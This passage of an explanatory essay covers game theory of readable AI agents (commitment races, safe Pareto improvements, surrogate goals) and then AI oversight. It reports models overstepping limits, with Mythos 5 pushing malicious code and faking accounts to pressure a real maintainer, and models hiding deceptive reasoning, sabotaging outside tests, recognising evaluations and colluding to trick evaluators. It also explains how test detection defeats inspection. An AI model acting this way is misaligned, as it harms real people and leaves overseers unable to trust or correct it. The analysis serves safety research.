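These two strategies therefore take from each other, as they do from Selfish, although both share with ordinary reciprocators like Mirror. Over the two rounds, each earns 4.11 when it could have earned 6.87. Glass suggests that this may be a more realistic way for cooperation to fail than plain greed, because each side correctly recognises that the other breaks its rules.

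He also simulated populations in which strategies with higher payoffs became more common. When this selection was strong, there were two stable outcomes:

- In about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator ended up with a third each, and Generous nearly disappeared.
- In the rest, Mirror had 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each.

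Almost every encounter in either population ends in sharing, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%. Chivalry and Cooperation coalition therefore lose a lot over a disagreement that matters little.

The second outcome is also less robust. It is stable only if sharing gives the recipient more than four times what the dictator loses, which requires an endowment of more than about 26 units. It disappears if about 11% of the people choosing strategies want to maximise total welfare instead of their own payoff.

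### How the judge reads

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule doesn't determine what happens, because each copy treats the other as it is treated whether both share or both take. FairBot seems to face the same circularity, but Löb's theorem resolves it. For Mirror, the judge has to choose the outcome. In one transcript, Claude reasoned that reciprocal strategies like tit for tat cooperate with each other and concluded that copies of Mirror would share.

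Glass defends this as the reading Mirror's author probably intended, but attributes the result to the judge rather than Mirror. The tournament also uses a single judge for both sides, whereas two real agents would each interpret the other's document with their own model. If one of them expected the other to take, Mirror's rule would require it to take as well.

Some of the judge's other decisions are debatable. For example, it had Cooperation coalition take from Anti-exploiter and Universalizability for being overly generous, even though both take from Selfish. If Cooperation coalition had shared with these two, it would have scored 57.7, level with Chivalry. A strategy that loses a share because the judge misreads its document loses 3.43, about five times as much as it loses by sharing once too often.

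Glass checked the decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of 81, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The five disputed decisions were all borderline cases like the ones above, and only one of the two models disagreed with the original judge on each. A safety filter wrongly blocked Claude Fable 5 in eight rounds involving Chivalry's document, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged those rounds instead.

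This is good evidence that current models interpret short, sincere documents in much the same way. The nine documents total only about 500 words, and none was written to mislead the judge.

### Honesty by rule

Players in Glass's game can't misrepresent their strategies, because the judge carries out the same text that the other players' strategies respond to. The rules also ban secret handshakes, which strategies could use to recognise their allies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs can be confusing, but the opponent still receives the actual code that runs.

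An AI agent that publishes a statement of its strategy may have no such constraint. Glass acknowledges that, outside the game, a reader would have to test the system, simulate it or study its internal workings, and that the system might be optimising for how it appears under those tests.

The models in Glass's tournament also never chose their own strategies. He cites a benchmark in which models that reason better defected more readily in games played once, and suggests that they would cooperate conditionally if they could read the opponent's policy. To test this, researchers would have to let such models write their own strategies for a game played once, where tit for tat can't produce cooperation.

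## Can readable agents still threaten each other?

A program that others can read makes its owner's threats credible, as well as its owner's promises. An ordinary threat is weak if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, because they would do better to back down once the victim refuses. But an owner can't change a program after submitting it, and anyone who reads it can see what it will do if they refuse.

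In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a threat can sustain an unequal deal in which Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates only 60% of the time. Bob's program always defects if Alice's doesn't accept the deal. She does best to accept, because she then gets 0.8 on average instead of at most 0. Her average is 1.2 less than if both always cooperated, while Bob's is only 0.4 more.

Bob, too, needs a reason to keep to the terms, because he would get 3 by always defecting against a program that always cooperates. So Alice's program cooperates only with the exact program Bob has submitted. He then gets at most 0 if he switches to another program, and the unequal deal is a program equilibrium, one of the many that the folk theorem allows.

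Alice could also have imposed terms on Bob by submitting DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. If Bob reads it before he writes his program, his best option is to cooperate fully, which gets him 2. But if he has already submitted the program that cooperates 60% of the time, DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation, and both players get 0.

### Committing first and refusing to read

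In the game of Chicken, each driver can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Alice commits to daring and Bob finds out before he chooses, he swerves, because swerving gets him 1 and daring gets him −9. Alice gets 5, as the leader in a leader-follower game.

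She can still get 5 if both players submit their programs at the same moment. Suppose her program dares without reading Bob's, while his reads hers and picks the best reply. The program that ignores its opponent then does better than the one that adapts. But if both programs dare without reading each other, both players get −9.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *q* that Bob's program will dare without reading hers, and that otherwise it will adapt to hers. Suppose also that two adaptive programs both swerve. If her program dares without reading his, she earns 5 − 14*q* on average, and if it adapts, she earns 3 − 2*q*. She should therefore dare without reading his if *q* is below 1/6. A driver in the original game makes the same calculation, so the choice of whether to read the other program is itself a game of Chicken.

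*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes how two players can each do what seems best and still cause such a crash. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing.

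Each employer expects the other's program to name its owner's favourite slot, but to switch if it reads a program that always names the other slot. The best reply is a program that always names one's own favourite slot. Both employers submit such a program, so they never meet. Each program is optimal given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions may rush to make commitments. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

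Which commitment comes "first" depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it makes its own, so it has an incentive to commit before it learns much about the others, even by reasoning about what they would do. All the agents would be better off if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner.

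In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war because their standards differ.

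The two standards can differ widely. Suppose each AI could gain at most 10. The second can have 10 as long as the first takes no more than 5, but beyond that, each extra unit for the first reduces the second's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives them 5 and 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If each AI has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands are incompatible, even though both are trying to be fair.

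Letting each agent withdraw a commitment that clashes with another's might help. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that published an agenda on such conflicts in April 2026, considers two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before seeing the other's demand. Either could have promised to lower its demand if the two clashed. But an opponent that reads this promise can exploit it by demanding more, so each AI may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

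Another reply is to ignore any threat that someone makes only because it might work. If carrying out a threat would leave Bob worse off and he can see that Alice will ignore it, he has no reason to make it. But this policy doesn't determine who is threatening whom. In Chicken, each driver can describe the other's commitment to dare as the threat and their own as a refusal to give in. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they both resist bullying but define it differently.

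A more flexible policy is to refuse excessive demands only some of the time. Suppose Alice thinks an equal split is fair and Bob demands 60%. If she accepts with probability 0.8 and he gets nothing when she refuses, he averages 48%, so he would do better to ask for half. If he demands 60% because he sincerely believes it is fair, they fight only a fifth of the time, rather than every time as they would if she always refused.

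### Would capable agents avoid this?

There is a good case that readable agents would avoid threats and costly fights. War leaves both sides with less than many available deals would, and even people who have thought about the problem only briefly can see it coming. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, who are much worse at making conditional agreements than programs that read each other. An agent that rushed into commitments because it was persuaded to act before it was too late might also be too easily misled to be dangerous.

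Kokotajlo replies that agents may make their commitments before they are wise enough to choose them well. An AI might commit by changing its own code, which is easier and more credible than a human vow. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and their reputations may matter less if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Humans do threaten and fight each other, especially where no authority can stop them. But Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

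*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist influence simply by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution may prevent disaster when agents' demands overlap slightly.

The disagreement is largely about timing. An agent's intelligence when the conflict breaks out may not help if the agent or its developers made the crucial commitment years earlier. None of these arguments rests on experiments with agents that can really bind themselves, so we can't use them to estimate how likely such conflicts are.

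### Making conflict less costly

Agents may be able to reduce the damage without agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army:

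| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates will raise one. The remaining four outcomes form a game much like Chicken, in which war follows if both delegates make demands.

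A country that expects the other to back down thinks it will get 2, so it won't agree to share the desert for 1. Instead, the countries tell their delegates not to raise an army, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war, at −3 for each country. To the delegates, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one did once both had armies. If the delegates would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country really gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

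In one equilibrium of the original game, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1. The countries can adopt them without knowing how often war would have happened, because the change can't make either country worse off.

The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

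Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, because a country with an army would easily defeat one without. A suitable program has the delegate play the new game if the other side's program does the same, and otherwise demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement is the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as default play gives each player at least their threat point.

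Sometimes only one player has to commit. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first robot always gains by stealing from the resource, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and tell the robot to value each outcome of honest work as much as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft. The second robot then stops guarding, and both owners are better off whichever projects the robots choose. The first owner could instead have committed to a favourite project, but the second owner might resist that as coercion.

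### Surrogate goals

The delegates in the desert have to dislike an outcome that does their countries no harm. A surrogate goal uses the same idea to deflect threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces surrogate goals to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes the method as adding a "meaningless" goal that draws threats away from what the agent really values.

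Suppose Bob threatens to burn down Alice's warehouse unless she pays him. She has an AI negotiate for her and designs it to care as much about a heap of scrap paper as about the warehouse. Bob can now threaten to burn the paper and expect the same response. If the negotiations fail, Alice loses only some paper.

Bob needs a reason to switch to the new threat. The research agenda suggests making it slightly easier for him to carry out, or having the AI care slightly more about the paper. If the difference is small, he has little reason to raise his demands. Surrogate goals reduce the damage when extortion fails, but Alice still pays as often as before.

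*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares surrogate goals with committing never to give in. A surrogate goal doesn't harm Bob, so he has no reason to resist it, and Alice doesn't have to work out who is in the stronger position. But Bob must be able to see that the AI really has the surrogate goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it hard to design a surrogate that Bob would prefer to target.

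### Programs that renegotiate

An agreement that makes war harmless may encourage countries to demand more. Their delegates still act as if war will follow when both sides make demands, but a government that expects no real war might appoint a more aggressive delegate. The other side will then refuse to take part.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side hadn't joined the agreement. A stricter condition is that it make the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an agreement. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

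There is also a gap in the original argument. It shows that the new instructions are better than the default ones, but a country might do better still with completely different instructions. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by starting from any program a player might want to submit and adding a procedure for renegotiation:

1. If the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate, play the original program.
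2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, play the improvement. Otherwise, keep to the original outcome.

In the scheduling example, each program can still demand its employer's favourite slot, but the two can agree to use slot 3 if their demands clash. Each employer then gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding such a fallback doesn't lower a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that nobody will treat them worse for it.

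The players might want different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. In a second version, each program names a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's set, and the programs choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, players are willing to renegotiate far enough that everyone gets at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff for swerving when the other driver dares. A player who holds out can't force a fallback they prefer to getting their way, so offering it doesn't reward aggression. No higher payoff can be guaranteed, because in such games some beliefs always lead players to accept no further improvement.

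The agenda questions the assumptions about beliefs, because an opponent might base its demands on a crude fact, such as whether a program renegotiates at all. The published procedure also offers its fallback too freely, which makes it exploitable, though the researchers think they can fix this. Each player must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and a cryptographic proof that a company ran the right weights doesn't provide that.

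### Which commitments are enough?

Countries and companies often can't show what their negotiators value. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that outsiders can check afterwards and that courts or reputations could enforce. In a token game, the players first commit to how they will act for each combination of token moves. They then write down their token moves, which have no effect in themselves.

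Their 2026 paper adds payments. Suppose Bob has a third option in Chicken, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0 whatever she does. He would never choose it, because swerving always gives him at least 1. But the players can use it in a token game:

| They write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
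| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither player is worse off, and most outcomes improve. However, they must still actually crash some of the time, because both would be more willing to dare if the outcome of two dares weren't bad enough.

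Without the option to concede, payments can't help in this game, because every outcome except a crash already gives the players a total of 6. They can still gain by selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they swerve instead of crashing and pay the 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises each player's average payoff from about 2.67 to 3.

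Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments offered safe improvements much more often than earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they let one player gain at the other's expense.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that earlier decisions could prevent this. For example, if a developer forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal once a war had cut it off from every human. The order of commitments may also matter. If an AI fixes its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal, its opponent may suspect that it chose those demands knowing that a failed negotiation would do it no harm.

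## What changes when the reader is an overseer?

An AI that negotiates for a company or a country also has an overseer, meaning someone who reads its policy to decide whether to release it, retrain it or shut it down. The overseer may be its developer, a customer or a government institute. Unlike Bob, overseers can choose which situations the agent faces and, if they are its developers, change a policy they don't like.

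### The inspection game

Game theorists model oversight as an inspection game. An agent that breaks a rule gains *g* if nobody inspects and loses *L* if somebody does. If the overseer inspects with probability *q*, breaking the rule is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average, and following it is worth 0. Inspection therefore deters the agent if *q* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*).

An inspection of an AI is often a test, an artificial situation in which breaking the rule does no harm. Suppose *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, so the threshold is 0.2. If half the situations the agent meets are tests, it loses 1.5 on average by breaking the rule, so it has good reason to comply.

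Now suppose the agent spots 90% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. Out of 100 situations, 50 are real and 50 are tests, 5 of which it misses. When it sees no sign of a test, the chance that it is in one is therefore 5/55, or about 0.09. This is below the threshold, so the agent gains about 0.55 on average by breaking the rule. It behaves well in 45 of the 50 tests and badly in all 50 real situations.

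The overseer could restore deterrence in several ways:

- make at least 71% of all situations tests
- raise *L* to at least 10
- make the tests realistic enough that the agent misses at least a quarter of them

If the agent spots 99% of tests, the overseer would need to make 96% of situations tests or raise *L* to 100. If it spots them all, more tests and larger penalties achieve nothing. Making the tests resemble real use therefore matters most.

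Another weakness of larger penalties is that they don't reduce violations if the overseer can't commit to an inspection rate. Suppose an inspection costs the overseer 1, and catching a violation is worth 20. In equilibrium, the agent breaks the rule 5% of the time, which makes the overseer indifferent about inspecting. Raising *L* from 4 to 9 halves the inspection rate from 20% to 10%, but the agent still breaks the rule 5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its own model of AI auditing. An overseer can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to inspect slightly more often than the threshold.

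Inspections can also miss violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. This combined chance has to reach the threshold.

### What does passing a test show?

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design tests for AI systems that may recognise the tests and respond strategically. In the paper's example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses the assistant for 10,000 real jobs. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that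 it prefers to sabotage real jobs.

If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of jobs regardless of circumstances, passing every test would reduce the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test can pass them all and then sabotage all 10,000 real jobs, so the company's estimate of the chance that it is misaligned should stay at 50%.

The result is more encouraging if the assistant can't distinguish tests from real jobs. It then has to sabotage both with the same probability *p*. If each act of sabotage in real use is worth 1 to it and honest work is worth nothing, its expected payoff is

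10,000 *p* (1 − *p*)^1000

A higher *p* means more sabotage per job but a lower chance of release, so the tests make the environment policy-dependent. The assistant's best choice is *p* = 1/1001. The company then catches it about 63% of the time, and if released, it sabotages about 10 jobs. The paper's formula also implies that if each honest job is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as an act of sabotage, its best policy is never to sabotage.

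A realistic assistant will recognise some situations and not others. Suppose 1% of real jobs contain something that could never appear in a test. The assistant can sabotage those jobs, about 100 in total, and still pass every test by behaving well everywhere else. More tests won't help, because it behaves well in all of them. But if tests are what often contain recognisable signs, as in the inspection game above, the assistant may misbehave whenever it sees no sign of a test. More tests then have a chance of catching it.

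These calculations assume that the assistant plans, but the same pattern can arise without planning. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers checked the replication rates of digital organisms in particular episodes to try to prevent them from replicating quickly. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

Some people would rather wait for more evidence before worrying about strategic AI. Kovařík and colleagues reply that such behaviour might go unnoticed and that remedies take time to develop. Others expect that developers will always be able to make convincing tests or detect scheming from a model's internal workings, which Kovařík and colleagues regard as speculation about future methods. They also find the evidence inconclusive for the opposite objection, that testing is bound to fail for a superintelligent AI and so creates a false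 sense of safety.

They also warn against taking their simple models too literally. If the assistant can't recognise tests, the company can make the expected harm as small as it likes by adding more, but this isn't true if the assistant can do harm that the company doesn't notice.

### Do models notice that they are being tested?

The argument for waiting has weakened since 2025. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned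 actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

In October, AISI published a study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

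This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they would act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't determine whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

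In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would in real use, which could make it look more dangerous than it is. Suspecting an alignment test could instead make a model look safer than it is.

Models also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI of simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. In four other incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

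Recognising a test doesn't necessarily improve behaviour, either. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

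In the inspection game, an agent that spots a test knows which rule it has to follow, but a real model may recognise a test and still guess wrongly what the overseer is looking for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

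### Making tests and real use look alike

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily models recognise each benchmark. An overseer could use it to replace the invented 90% above with a measured figure.

Building tests from real use can make them more realistic. According to TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026), OpenAI samples users' conversations with its released models and has an unreleased model respond to them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this "deployment simulation" alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. But recorded conversations can't cover situations that no user has yet created. Long tasks are also harder to imitate, because somebody has to simulate the tools the model uses, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that their simulated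 results were fabricated.

In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose the reverse, making real use look more like a test. This works just as well in the inspection game. If the signs of a test appear as often in real use as in tests, the agent learns nothing from them, and the chance that it is being tested returns to one half.

Doubt about what is real deters an agent that expects a penalty for misbehaving in a test. But it may make an agent more likely to misbehave if that agent is careful only when it thinks somebody could get hurt. Mythos 5 could be such an agent, since it attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated.

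### Training on what the reader sees

So far the overseer has used tests to measure a policy. A developer can also train on the results, for example by penalising any misbehaviour that a reader notices.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of tasks and the reader notices 80% of these cases, so the agent is penalised in 8% of tasks. Training could halve the penalties by making the agent misbehave half as often or by making its misbehaviour half as likely to be noticed, and the reader would see the same improvement either way. If misbehaviour earns reward, perhaps because it is a quick way to finish a task, the agent gets more reward by hiding it than by stopping. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs while keeping the undesirable behaviour.

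A policy that has changed only in appearance has, in effect, found an undetectable deviation. Penalties can still work, since the easiest way to look honest may often be to act honestly. But once a developer has trained against a reader, a good result from that reader is weaker evidence. To find out what training has changed, the developer needs a check that training didn't use. It also helps to stop rewarding the misbehaviour.

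Which decision theory an agent seems to follow can also depend on what its overseer scores. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose only goal is a high score from an overseer, who estimates how well things went. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

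If the overseer sees the winnings, the score reflects them, so a causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, as usual. If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, the score depends on how the overseer reasons. An evidential overseer estimates winnings of $900,000 if the agent takes one box and $101,000 if it takes both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because doing so causes a higher score. Under a causal overseer, taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more, so even an evidential agent takes both.

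A developer can therefore get the ex ante optimal policy here from a causal agent by scoring its choices instead of its winnings. The agent will then reproduce any mistakes in the developer's estimates.

### Reading weights and reading behaviour

A model's weights determine what it would do in every situation, including those that no test covers, but nobody can yet work this out for a large model from its weights alone. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, often look at a model's internal activity while it processes particular inputs, so they still need inputs that resemble real use. Kovařík and colleagues add that an advanced AI might know about such checks and try to make them less informative.

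A model's internal activity can show that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The classifier at each model's best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Anthropic has tried to find out whether awareness of being tested affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge model scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed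 the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour became better or worse.

To answer that, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. However, they knew what to look for because they had trained the difference in themselves, and the developer of an ordinary model doesn't have that knowledge.

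Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable way to predict its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 in the middle of the original incident, with simulated tools, and added up to 16 clarifications to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With more clarifications, the model more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

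The model's written reasoning can mislead a reader too. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They suspect training favoured reasoning that allows a model to finish its task, but their evidence is indirect.

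For now, a model's behaviour in realistic situations is a better guide to what it will do than its internal activity. Reading that activity is most useful for checking whether the model found a test convincing, which behaviour alone can't show.

### Open to overseers, open to each other

In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues studied, Alice and the AI's maker could both gain when she could simulate the AI before trusting it, provided the AI couldn't tell it was being simulated. An overseer is in Alice's position. People who can check an AI before relying on it can trust it with more, which also benefits its developer.

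Openness among the overseen agents can have the opposite effect. Some AI oversight methods have one agent check another. In debate, for example, two models argue and a judge relies on each to expose the other's mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent is tempted to report the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means covering for each other.

If neither agent can read the other's policy, both report, as the overseer wants. But if they can read each other's policies, they can keep each other silent in the same way that programs sustain cooperation. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs generally cooperated more when they were more transparent to each other, so the researchers suggest controlling how much overseen agents can learn about one another.

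There are signs that AI agents can work together against an overseer. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of agents that collaborated to trick an evaluator. Some of these agents reportedly ended their own runs to get information for the others. These reports don't show that the agents read each other's policies, since the agents may just have had the same goal.

It therefore matters who receives the information. If a developer shows an agent's weights only to an auditor, the auditor can check the agent, but other agents can't use the weights to predict it. Publishing the weights allows both. Even if the weights are secret, agents built on the same model may already expect to act alike. Using different models to check each other should reduce this problem.

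Rival AIs could use conditional commitments to avoid wars that neither side wants, but only if each can verify the other's policy. An overseer who stops AIs from reading each other's policies in order to prevent collusion also prevents these commitments.
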